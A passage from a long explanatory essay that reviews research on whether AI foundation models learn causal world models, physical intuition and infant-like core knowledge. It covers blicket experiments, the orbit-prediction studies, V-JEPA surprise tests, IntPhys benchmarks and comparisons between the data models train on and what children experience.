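and the rate without one is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%. Someone who only wants to predict whether a glass will break should therefore look at whether the person has a tray.

The second level is intervening, or setting a variable from outside. If the manager makes everyone use a tray, half of the tray users will be careless, and the breakage rate becomes 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%. The rate is also 11% if the manager bans trays, so trays make no difference. They seemed to help only because carefulness affects both tray use and breakage. In Pearl's notation, P(break | tray) is 3.8% but P(break | do(tray)) is 11%.

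The third level is imagining what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose someone broke a glass while carrying it without a tray. Would it have survived on a tray? The manager can't tell from the experiment. Trays may do nothing, in which case the glass would have broken anyway. Or they may save some glasses from being dropped while causing just as many others to slide off and break, in which case a tray might have saved this one. Both possibilities give the same 11% breakage rate, so the manager would have to know how trays work.

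Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, cite a theorem that observations alone can almost never answer every question about interventions. A manager who had recorded only trays and breakages couldn't tell this café from one where trays do protect glasses. If the records also showed who was careful, the manager could compare careful people with and without trays, but would have to suspect that carefulness mattered before recording it.

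### Causal knowledge copied from text

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) concludes that large language models "cannot be causal", and proposes that they often answer causal questions correctly because text contains causal facts. If many people write that making staff use trays didn't reduce breakages, a model can learn which answer usually follows a question about trays, much as it learns which word follows "the capital of France is". According to the paper, the model has learned correlations between statements about causes and recites those statements like a parrot, and the models of 2023 didn't do even that very well.

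This is a good reason not to be impressed when a model states that smoking causes cancer. But most people also know this only because somebody told them, and we don't usually conclude that they don't understand causation. We expect them to use what they have heard, and to investigate when nobody has the answer. A fairer test would therefore examine the model on a system that no text describes.

A model could also learn from text how to investigate causes. If a cook's notes compare the same cake with and without baking powder, a reader can learn both the result and the method of changing one ingredient at a time, then apply that method to a cake nobody has baked before.

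*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen et al., 2023) shows that artificial agents trained only passively can learn strategies for finding causes and use them once they are allowed to act, particularly when the training data includes explanations. The settings were simplified, and Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. They expected that further training in an active setting, which many current models get, would generally make a model's strategies more robust.

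### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ ÷ *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. Newton's law also covers cases that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as what would happen if something gave the planet a push.

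In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's law of gravity, which explains them. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in systems it hadn't seen.

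A network that had learned Newton's law should need very little extra training to calculate forces. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a much simpler method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

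The team also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and a number for each of ten of those moments, and had to predict the other 440 numbers. The team didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces. The models mostly did badly, although any of them could presumably have recited Newton's law. This looks like repeating the law without understanding it, but the test covered only five solar systems, and a physics student might also have taken a while to recognise the numbers as forces.

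Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the larger network's failure partly to how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. The network therefore started with no idea that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001, and it never fully learned the layout of space. Liu and colleagues gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added some noise during training so that it would learn to cope with its own errors. They then varied how many past positions it could see, and measured how accurately they could read two kinds of quantity from its internal states, where 1 is perfect:

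| Past positions visible | Forces | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given only two positions, which are enough to show the planet's speed and direction, the network calculated something very close to Newton's forces. Given 100 positions, it used a method closer to Kepler's, fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it.

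The version that fitted ellipses made better predictions, because a long record averages out the noise. So training a network only to predict can favour the solution that captures less about causes. If a passing object gave the planet a push, a network that calculated forces should follow the new path almost immediately, while one that fitted ellipses would make worse predictions because it would still be using positions from before the push.

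The experiment shows that an ordinary transformer can represent forces, and that the failure in the original study wasn't inevitable. It doesn't show that a network would find Newton's law without help. Liu and colleagues already knew that Newton's equations need only two positions, so choosing that number built in some of the answer. AXIOM's designers did the same when they assumed that objects interact at close range. Liu and colleagues' simulation was also easier, since every sun had the same mass.

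### Do video models follow physical laws?

Video models train on far more varied motion than a list of planetary positions contains. The survey *World Models* (2026) still concludes that they learn regularities, such as that dropped objects usually fall, rather than physical laws as firm constraints.

One way to test them is to ask for two objects in the same video, so that a law determines how the two should compare. For example, a pendulum four times as long as another should take twice as long to swing. *Principia* (2026) uses comparisons of this kind and gives seven examples from a model called Omni. Omni got friction right, with blocks of different mass sliding for the same time. In the other six examples, it made these mistakes:

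- Pendulums of different lengths took about the same time to swing.
- A ball launched from a greater height didn't travel further than one launched from lower down.
- A ball dropped from higher up didn't bounce proportionally higher.
- A hollow cylinder rolled down a slope faster than a solid one, when it should have been slower, and extra cylinders appeared at the top.
- A block hanging on a spring grew larger.
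- Colliding blocks moved implausibly.

These are single videos, so they can't show how often Omni fails. But several of the mistakes, such as a pendulum swinging at the wrong speed, would be easy to miss if each object were alone in the picture.

*Apple-π* (2026) found that video models generally do worse when a scene involves several physical laws in turn. If a ball rolls off a table and hits a block, for example, the model has to carry the ball's speed and direction from one stage to the next. The models also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the laws were the same. *NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in models that answer questions about videos. The 56 vision-language models it tested, all but two of them open-weight, did reasonably well on common sense but struggled with Newtonian physics.

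However, a model may have learned a physical law even if its videos break it, just as a person who understands pendulums might still draw one badly. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) makes this point after testing whether the networks inside video generators respond correctly to forces. It found that they reproduce physical laws to varying degrees, even though their training objective didn't include these laws. So video models probably contain some physical knowledge, but it is patchy and doesn't always show in the videos they generate. That is a problem for a robot like 1X's NEO, which takes its movements from a generated video.

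### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt proved that any agent which adapts well to a large enough range of changes made to its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model. As the agent's decisions approach the best possible ones, the model approaches the true one. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

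The proof works by extracting the model from the agent's decisions. To see how, suppose an agent can insure a glass worth €1 for 50 cents, so that it should buy insurance if the chance of breakage is above 50%. We tell it that we will smash the glass with probability *q*, and otherwise give it to a random member of staff who must use a tray. An agent that knows the true effect of imposing trays, 11%, should start buying when

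*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.11 = 0.5

which gives *q* = 0.44. An agent that had confused imposing a tray with observing one would use 3.8% instead of 11%, and wouldn't start buying until *q* was 0.48. The point at which the agent changes its mind therefore reveals what it has learned about interventions. With enough questions of this kind, one can reconstruct the whole causal model.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable in its environment, and with random mixtures of those changes. The theorem also assumes that the agent is told what has changed, and that the best decision depends on the state of the environment. The agent's decision can't affect the things that determine the outcome, as buying insurance doesn't affect the glass. Richens and Everitt expect to be able to drop this last condition, which excludes most of what robots do.

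Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. Here the agent has to pursue many different goals, each with up to *n* steps, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent. From its choices, one can work out the probability *P* that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

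√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ]

If the true probability is 50% and *δ* is 10%, the error is at most about 11 percentage points for an agent that can handle 50-step goals, and about three points for one that can handle 500-step goals.

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, a robot could choose between trying to have a sticky drawer open at most 20 times in 50 pulls and trying to have it open more than 20 times. Varying the threshold shows where the robot switches from one goal to the other, and so how often it expects the drawer to open. Richens, Abel and colleagues tried a simplified version in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the probabilities fairly accurately even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem assumes they don't.

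This second proof assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't. The proof also doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, because such an agent can behave perfectly without having learned any of the probabilities.

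The world model in the second theorem also contains less causal information than the one in the first. Suppose a fan and a lamp always come on together when a robot presses a switch. The robot can plan well without knowing whether the lamp gets its power through the fan, which would matter only if someone else unplugged the fan. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

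The two theorems show what must be true of a model if it is robust or general enough, and the orbit network clearly wasn't. They don't show that any existing foundation model has learned causes, that an agent uses its world model to plan, or that the world model is a separate, recognisable component. They also don't guarantee that training will succeed, because an agent can't tell which causal model is correct if its data fit several. But they do make it hard to maintain that a machine could match human flexibility by correlations alone. If foundation models have no causal knowledge, they should fail in some changed or unfamiliar situations, and researchers can test this.

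### Blickets

One such test, from developmental psychology, uses a blicket detector, a machine that lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are on it. Any blicket turns it on under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires all the blickets together. The learner must find out which objects are blickets and which rule applies. With four objects, there are 16 possible sets of blickets and two rules, making 32 hypotheses.

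The AND rule is harder to discover. If object A lights up the machine by itself, A is a blicket, but if A and B light it up together, the learner still has to check whether either object would have done so alone. In earlier studies, adults who only watched demonstrations tended to assume an OR rule even when the evidence favoured AND, while four-year-olds followed the evidence.

Early language models were bad at causal reasoning. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) found that Google's LaMDA did worse at it than at anything else in a set of children's tasks, and suggested that language alone might not teach a system to discover new causes. By 2025 models could handle OR rules but did worse with AND rules. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) let models choose up to 32 actions in a text version of the game. With eight objects, some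 explored less efficiently than a program that acted at random. Even when GPT-4o was given the results of a nearly ideal series of tests, it did worse on AND rules than on OR rules.

GX-Chen and colleagues also gave models the same ambiguous evidence that psychologists had given to adults and four-year-olds. Most of the models responded like the adults, not the children, perhaps because they had learned from text that adults wrote. The models also explored less when the rule was OR, whereas the rule made little difference to how much children explored.

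Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let adults choose their own tests too. The table shows how often each person or model identified both the rule and the exact set of blickets among four objects:

| | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 (94%) | 34 of 51 (67%) |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 (100%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
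| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 (79%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 (46%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |

GPT-5 did better than the adults, and when it succeeded with an AND rule it used slightly fewer tests on average (10.4 compared with 11.2). Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models fell short of the "top" humans, whom they defined as participants who got everything right. No model could therefore have beaten them on accuracy. The top six also used fewer tests than GPT-5 (8.5), though it isn't surprising that a few selected people needed fewer than a model's average.

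GPT-5's 24 successes aren't independent, because they covered only six arrangements of blickets, four times each. The blicket game is also well known, and GPT-5 may have recognized it even though this experiment renamed the blickets "nexioms". But GPT-5 couldn't have learned from its training text which two objects were the right ones in a particular game. It had to choose interventions and learn from the results, which is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only recite causal facts.

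Who chooses the tests can also affect how well people learn. Under the AND rule, 69% of participants who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who saw exactly the same evidence by watching someone else's tests. A third group planned their own tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12% succeeded. People seem to learn best when the evidence answers the question they have in mind. Samiei and colleagues found that language models, by contrast, didn't consistently gain from choosing their own interventions.

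Other research suggests that models and people reason about causes differently. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 language models with people on 11 tasks in which two causes could produce the same effect. For example, if a lawn is wet and you learn that the sprinkler was on, you should become less confident that it rained. People typically lower their confidence too little. Most of the models didn't share this bias. They followed the stated rules more strictly, while people seemed to allow for causes that nobody had mentioned. The models' approach is more correct in a puzzle, but it may work less well in ordinary life, where there usually are unmentioned causes.

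### Finding the fault in an unfamiliar system

An environment with four objects and two rules is very small. *CausaLab* (2026) tests models on networks of three to seven variables. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 90% with three variables to 18% with five, while GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting still got 92% with five. Observation alone raised the models' accuracy on the task but didn't improve their maps of what causes what. Similarly, the café manager could learn to predict breakages well without finding out that trays don't matter.

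*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives newer models a much larger problem. The output of a greenhouse, data centre, hospital ward or similar system has dropped, and the model has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a fix. It can choose from about 25 controls and 26 measurements. In each experiment it either records 400 units as they are or changes the settings on 400 new ones. The controls have realistic names, but the researchers assigned their causal roles at random, so a model that relied on what usually causes what would do badly.

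Each system has one of nine causal structures, all of which are designed to defeat anyone who goes by correlations. In one of them, the data point in the wrong direction. (For instance, gardeners may water wilting plants the most, so that the plants which get the most water look the worst.) The table shows how often three models found a fix that achieved at least 90% of the possible improvement, for six of the structures:

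| Structure | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something that merely accompanies the cause looks like the cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| The correlation points the wrong way | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Only a middling dose works | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Two separate causes both need fixing | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

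To pass overall, a model also had to give a mostly correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models each passed in less than 4%.

Chen and colleagues could trace every experiment to see how the models failed. Most open-weight models individually tested a control that really affected the cause in fewer than half of the systems. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the dose or combination that worked. When a model tried a fix that worked, it almost always recommended it. So the models could mostly recognise a solution but had difficulty searching for one. Memory was part of the problem for some models, since each had to rely on its own notes and stored data to remember earlier results.

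A second set of tasks in *ACED* asks specific causal questions, so the model doesn't have to work out what to investigate. On the simplest of these, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 100%, Opus 5.5 98% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%. Gemini's result suggests that a model can be good at answering a causal question and very bad at finding the right one to ask. But GPT-6 Astra, the best model at repairs, scored only 62% on the same questions. The two sets used different procedures for running the models, which may partly explain these results, and it would be unwise to judge any model's causal ability from one score alone.

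These results don't fit the idea that foundation models know only correlations, because GPT-6 Astra often succeeded at repair tasks where relying on correlations usually fails. The results also show that GPT-6 Astra's causal reasoning is far from robust in the sense that Richens and Everitt's theorem requires. How the models compare with people is less clear, because Chen and colleagues didn't test people on the repair tasks. An experienced engineer given 15 experiments and 25 unfamiliar controls might also miss a second cause.

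## Do models have the basic understanding that infants have?

An engineer looking for a fault in an unfamiliar greenhouse assumes that the pumps still exist when a door hides them. Infants seem to expect this of objects before they can talk. Critics doubt that foundation models have such basic expectations, however well they do at harder tasks, and the models of 2024 and 2025 did badly on many tests of these expectations. The best models of 2026 have improved a lot on one difficult test, but they still make far more mistakes than people do.

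### What five-month-olds seem to know

The idea of core knowledge, developed mainly by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, is that people start life with a few specialised systems for thinking about objects, agents, number and space, and that later learning builds on them. The object system, for instance, leads infants to expect that things hold together, move along continuous paths and can't pass through each other. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) note in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that researchers have documented a similar grasp of objects in other primates, crows and chicks. Supporters of core knowledge take this as a sign that the systems evolved long ago.

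Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, an infant sees two similar events, one of them impossible. If infants look longer at the impossible event, psychologists usually interpret this as surprise.

The classic example concerns object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when nobody can see them. Jean Piaget had noticed that young babies don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it is still there. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested five-month-olds without requiring them to search. Each infant first watched a screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box in the screen's path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when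 it reached the box. In the impossible event, the screen kept going until it lay flat, as though the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already seen that movement many times.

Critics suggested that infants just prefer to watch more movement. Baillargeon reported in 1987 that infants had no such preference when there was no box, but Susan Rivera and colleagues found one in 1999. Other experiments with quite different set-ups also suggest that young infants have expectations about hidden objects, so the case doesn't depend on the drawbridge experiment.

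It is harder to say how much of this understanding is innate. A five-month-old has spent over a thousand hours awake, which is plenty of time to learn about objects by watching them. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes innate content, such as the concept of an object, from innate learning machinery. A baby might be born without the concept of an object but with a way of learning it quickly.

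### Good at hard questions and bad at easy ones

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of core knowledge in foundation models, reported in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*. They wrote 1,503 questions about pictures and videos, covering 12 abilities, and tested 230 models on them using 11 different prompts. In one type of question, someone hides a ball under a cup and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is.

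Li and colleagues arranged the abilities by Piaget's stages of development, from infancy to later childhood. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of these abilities. One of the two OpenAI models had the highest overall score among the proprietary models, and the other had the highest among the reasoning models.

| Ability | Stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
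| Permanence | Early | 88 | 53 | 57 |
| Continuity (an object stays one thing as it moves) | Early | 79 | 63 | 64 |
| Perspective (what someone else can see) | Middle | 92 | 43 | 55 |
| Intuitive physics | Middle | 92 | 59 | 75 |
| Conservation (pouring water into a taller glass doesn't add any) | Middle | 89 | 70 | 78 |
| Intentions (what someone wants) | Late | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Mechanical reasoning | Late | 88 | 78 | 85 |
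| Tool use | Late | 92 | 97 | 98 |

The models generally did worst on things that children learn first. However, GPT-4o was slightly better than people at seeing where one object ends and another begins, which is also an early ability.

Larger models didn't reliably close the gap. As models grew, performance improved significantly less on seven of the nine early and middle abilities than on the late ones, and it got worse on perspective questions. Training models to reason at length made no significant difference to ten of the twelve abilities.

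Li and colleagues also checked whether correct answers came from understanding. They altered the scenes for 45 questions so that each question had the opposite answer. One question used a picture of a bridge that appears to get narrower in the distance. A model that has merely learned the usual answer to such questions will get the original right and the altered version wrong. A model that judges by appearances may get the original wrong and the altered version right by luck.

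Both patterns appeared, and GPT-4o was among the models that relied on shortcuts. Most models beat chance on both versions, but almost none scored about equally well on the two, as people did. Larger models weren't consistently closer to people. With only 45 pairs, a single model's score could easily be off by ten percentage points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one model's result.

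### Why the order matters

Suppose a girl puts a toy in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box. To predict that she will look in the basket, a child needs to know that the toy still exists when it is out of sight and that the girl didn't see it move. If a model can predict where the girl will look but loses track of a ball under a cup, it is probably using another method, perhaps based on the many similar stories in its training text.

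That would be evidence against a human-like developmental structure and a reason to expect strange failures, but it wouldn't show that the model is unintelligent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other routes to general intelligence, but they suspect that core knowledge reflects principles any intelligent agent would need, since other animals have some of it too.

Their evidence about how the abilities depend on each other is mixed. Models that did well on permanence, continuity and spatial questions weren't much more likely to do well on the later abilities, which suggests that the later ones don't build on them. But scores on most of the 12 abilities, including those three, predicted performance on 26 other benchmarks, so the models' advanced skills probably have something to do with the basic ones.

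The order of the stages is also debatable. Li and colleagues put understanding intentions in the last stage, but Spelke counts knowledge of agents among the systems that infants start with. So one of the models' best "advanced" abilities may be a basic one. A simpler reading of the scores is that the models were bad at tracking where things are and what is visible from where, and good at questions they could answer by naming what is in the picture and using knowledge from text. Questions about choosing the right tool for a job are probably an example of the latter.

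### Surprise in video models

If the weakness comes from learning mostly through text, a model that learns from video might not share it. Garrido and colleagues tested this with V-JEPA, the predecessor of the V-JEPA 2 model that Meta adapted for robots. Both models predict vectors instead of pixels.

Their test copied the infant experiments. V-JEPA watched the start of a clip and predicted the vectors for the next few frames, and the researchers used its error as a measure of surprise:

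| predicted vectors − actual vectors |

The tests used pairs of clips that were the same except for one impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. V-JEPA succeeded if its prediction error was larger for the impossible clip. Without any training for the task, it succeeded on 98% of pairs in a benchmark called IntPhys, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel-lab. A model that predicts pixels and two multimodal language models did little better than untrained networks. The language models had to say in words which clip was impossible.

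V-JEPA was good at object permanence and continuity but showed no significant understanding of collisions. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system doesn't need built-in core knowledge to understand intuitive physics. Even if that is right, infants might still be born with such knowledge, because a network that learns something from video shows only that the video contains the information needed to learn it.

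The 98% now looks doubtful. In the original IntPhys, the faint background noise changes abruptly at one frame of the impossible clip, where the makers spliced two renderings together. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026), Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues wrote a program that checks only for this change. It identified 99.8% of the impossible clips without representing objects or motion.

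When Villar-Corrales and colleagues removed the clue, scores fell from 87% to 69% for the best version of V-JEPA 2 and from 99% to 71% for their own model. They didn't rerun the original V-JEPA. The clue may also have inflated the results of *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), which found that the middle layers of V-JEPA 2 distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys clips with about 85–95% accuracy. The scores without the clue are still well above chance, so video models seem to learn something about how objects behave, but much less than the earlier results suggested.

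The GRASP result is uncertain for a different reason. For each property, Garrido and colleagues chose the number of input frames that gave each model its best score. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports that the original V-JEPA scored only 51% with a fixed set-up, although it may have tested a different size of the model.

There is also a question about what the prediction error measures. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, made clips of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap:

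| | Platform | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The ball stops | Possible | Impossible |
| The ball keeps falling | Impossible | Possible |

V-JEPA 2's average error was higher whenever the ball stopped, so it was higher for a ball that came to rest on a platform than for one that fell straight through it. If Hristov and colleagues had tested only the gap, V-JEPA 2 would have seemed to understand that balls need support. Critics of the drawbridge experiment made a similar argument, that the infants were responding to the movement and not to its impossibility.

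A model might still contain physical knowledge that doesn't show in its errors. Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's internal vectors, and it distinguished possible from impossible events about 58% of the time on a harder benchmark, IntPhys 2. The same kind of classifier scored 49% when trained on the vectors of a model that had learned to reconstruct pixels. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) also used classifiers, but found that several video generators did about as well as V-JEPA 2 on this benchmark, with every model scoring between roughly 55% and 68%. Predicting in an abstract space may help, but it doesn't appear to be the only way to learn intuitive physics.

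However, video generators differ a lot in how often they show a held object falling. In *Foresight at the Event Boundary* (2026), the object dropped and landed in over 93% of clips from Runway and Veo, but stayed held in every clip from Cosmos-Predict-2.5.

### A harder test and newer models

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that is closer to ordinary life. Its 1,416 videos show realistic scenes made in a game engine. Each hides the important object at some point, behind something else or by moving the camera. The videos come in groups of four, so that an event possible in one setting is impossible in another. For example, a ball can roll straight down a clear path, but not if there is a brick in the way.

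| | Correct answers on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 58% |
| Gemini-4 Argon | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77% |
| People | 96% |

The scores for the first three models come from the original study, which reported each model's best run. Villar-Corrales and colleagues quote the two 2026 scores from the AI Dashboard, which the Center for AI Safety introduced in *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The dashboard may have used different videos or prompts, so the comparison is approximate. But the improvement is too large to dismiss, and GPT-6 Astra's score is about three-fifths of the way from guessing to human performance.

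It also reverses the result of Garrido and colleagues. Multimodal language models now do much better than the video models that Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested, which still performed no better than chance on IntPhys 2, even when they only had to compare two clips.

Some of the earlier failures probably had more to do with how the models were tested than with their grasp of physics. In Bordes and colleagues' tests, Gemini's interface took only one frame per second of video, and a ball can pass through a wall in less than a second. They stretched the videos to compensate, but most models did worse with more frames. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when it could answer "yes" or "no" instead of 1 or 0, and one version of Qwen couldn't follow the 1-or-0 instruction at all. Li and colleagues found that a short description of the concept behind a question raised accuracy by more than six percentage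 points, so the models had some relevant knowledge they weren't using.

Psychologists had the same problem with Piaget's test, since a baby might fail to search for a toy only because searching is difficult. They used looking-time experiments to avoid this. A model's wrong answer is similarly weak evidence that it lacks a concept, unless the model can see the scene clearly and understands the question. Failure on an altered scene is better evidence, because a model that gets the original right can presumably see the scene and understand the question.

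It is unclear how the newest models would do on the altered scenes or on Li and colleagues' 12 abilities. Villar-Corrales and colleagues found that a large gap remains between models and humans on some other simple tasks. In one, the model hears an object being struck several times and must choose which of two silent videos shows the right number of strikes. Gemini-4 Argon averaged 65% on this and similar tasks, which involved timing, size, material and location. Human scores ranged from 84% to 99% across the benchmark.

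### Expectations about other people

Infants also have expectations about agents. In a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward, infants repeatedly watched a hand reach for one of two toys. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. Infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it reached for the same toy in its new place, as if they understood what the person wanted.

Gandhi, Stojnic, Lake and Dillon turned experiments like this into the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which uses animations of simple shapes. In a later study, 11-month-olds expected the shapes to pursue consistent goals, but several neural networks did not. The networks were small and had been trained on the benchmark's animations, so the result is only weak evidence about today's foundation models.

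Understanding other people's beliefs is harder than understanding their goals. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), a set of tasks for small language models, draws on two well-known findings. Between the ages of three and five, children start to pass spoken tests like the one about the girl and her toy. But in a 2005 looking-time experiment, 15-month-olds already seemed to expect a person to search where she wrongly believed an object to be. Other laboratories have had trouble replicating some of the infant findings, so when this understanding begins is still disputed.

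Foundation models have an advantage on tests that describe people in words, because the stories they learn from are full of what people want and believe. They have more difficulty working out what people can see. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, o1 was better than people at identifying intentions but far worse at working out someone else's view of a scene. It would be very unusual for a child to be able to explain what her mother wanted but not whether her mother could see the biscuit tin.

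### Do abilities appear in the same order?

A finished model's strengths and weaknesses don't show the order in which it acquired them. Aw and colleagues came closer to measuring that order. They trained a model on video from cameras that young children wore on their heads. The model sees one frame and about a tenth of the next, and predicts the rest. To find an object, a program shifts one small patch of the picture and checks what else moves in the model's prediction. If the handle of a cup moves with the rim, they are probably parts of the same object.

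They then tested the model at many points during training, and calculated how far into training each ability reached 80% of its eventual improvement:

| Ability | Share of training |
|---|---|
| Judging which of two points is further away | 5% |
| Predicting what happens when a hand moves an object | 9% |
| Tracking movement | 17% |
| Separating objects from their surroundings | 70% |

The model appeared to predict how objects move long before it could reliably mark out where they end, which would be strange if physical understanding builds on a concept of objects. But the tests differ in difficulty and scoring, and Aw and colleagues warn against reading the figures as a true order of development. They leave the comparison with children to future work, because it would require matched tests for both. The physics test doesn't cover object permanence, since the model processes only two frames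 at a time.

The model is also relevant to the dispute about innateness. It learned everything about particular objects from video, but its designers provided the learning method and the programs that extract depth, movement and objects from the video. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could have given infants something similar. Their result challenges the strongest claims about innate concepts, though much of the model was still built in.

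*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 finished models of different sizes with 1,547 children aged five to 12, using pictures as well as text. According to the paper, other researchers have compared models' learning trajectories with human development, but many of them rewrote children's picture tasks as text. In mathematics, sentence understanding and reasoning about other people's minds, the smallest models made mistakes like those of less able children, who were often younger, and larger models were more like the more able children. There was no such general trend in vocabulary or visual pattern puzzles.

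The models also differed from children in being relatively better at fractions and worse at addition. All of them scored close to chance at recognising rotated shapes, even GPT 5.3, which got every mathematics question in the comparison right. Tan and colleagues reduced the pictures to 512 by 512 pixels and limited the length of the answers, which may have lowered the strongest models' scores. Developers also train small and large models separately, so a resemblance between models of increasing size and children of increasing age doesn't show that any one model developed its abilities in the order children do.

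## Do models learn as much from as little experience as children do?

Models trained from scratch generally seem to need far more experience than children do, although grammar is a partial exception. After pretraining, the newest models can learn an unfamiliar puzzle game in fewer moves than a typical person. Which result matters more depends partly on whether pretraining counts as experience or as a stand-in for evolution.

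### Words, bytes and evolution

A child hears about 100 million words by early adolescence, or about 23,000 words a day for 12 years. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A child would need over a million years to hear that many words at the same rate.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, objects that words are only a small part of what a child takes in. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

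16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

At about four bytes per token, Llama 3's text comes to 6 × 10¹³ bytes, so the two are comparable. (In an earlier version, LeCun assumed 20 megabytes a second, which put the child far ahead.)

The word count leaves out everything a child sees and touches. The byte count overstates how much a child has to learn from, because most of the bytes are repetitive. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes, over 20 times as much as the complete works of Shakespeare, and learns very little from it. People born blind learn without any of this visual data.

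The amount of visual data alone doesn't explain the gap between models and children. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times the 16,000 hours seen by the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison, yet it did only a little better than guessing on IntPhys 2. By September, Figure's Index was taking in 16,000 hours about every eight hours.

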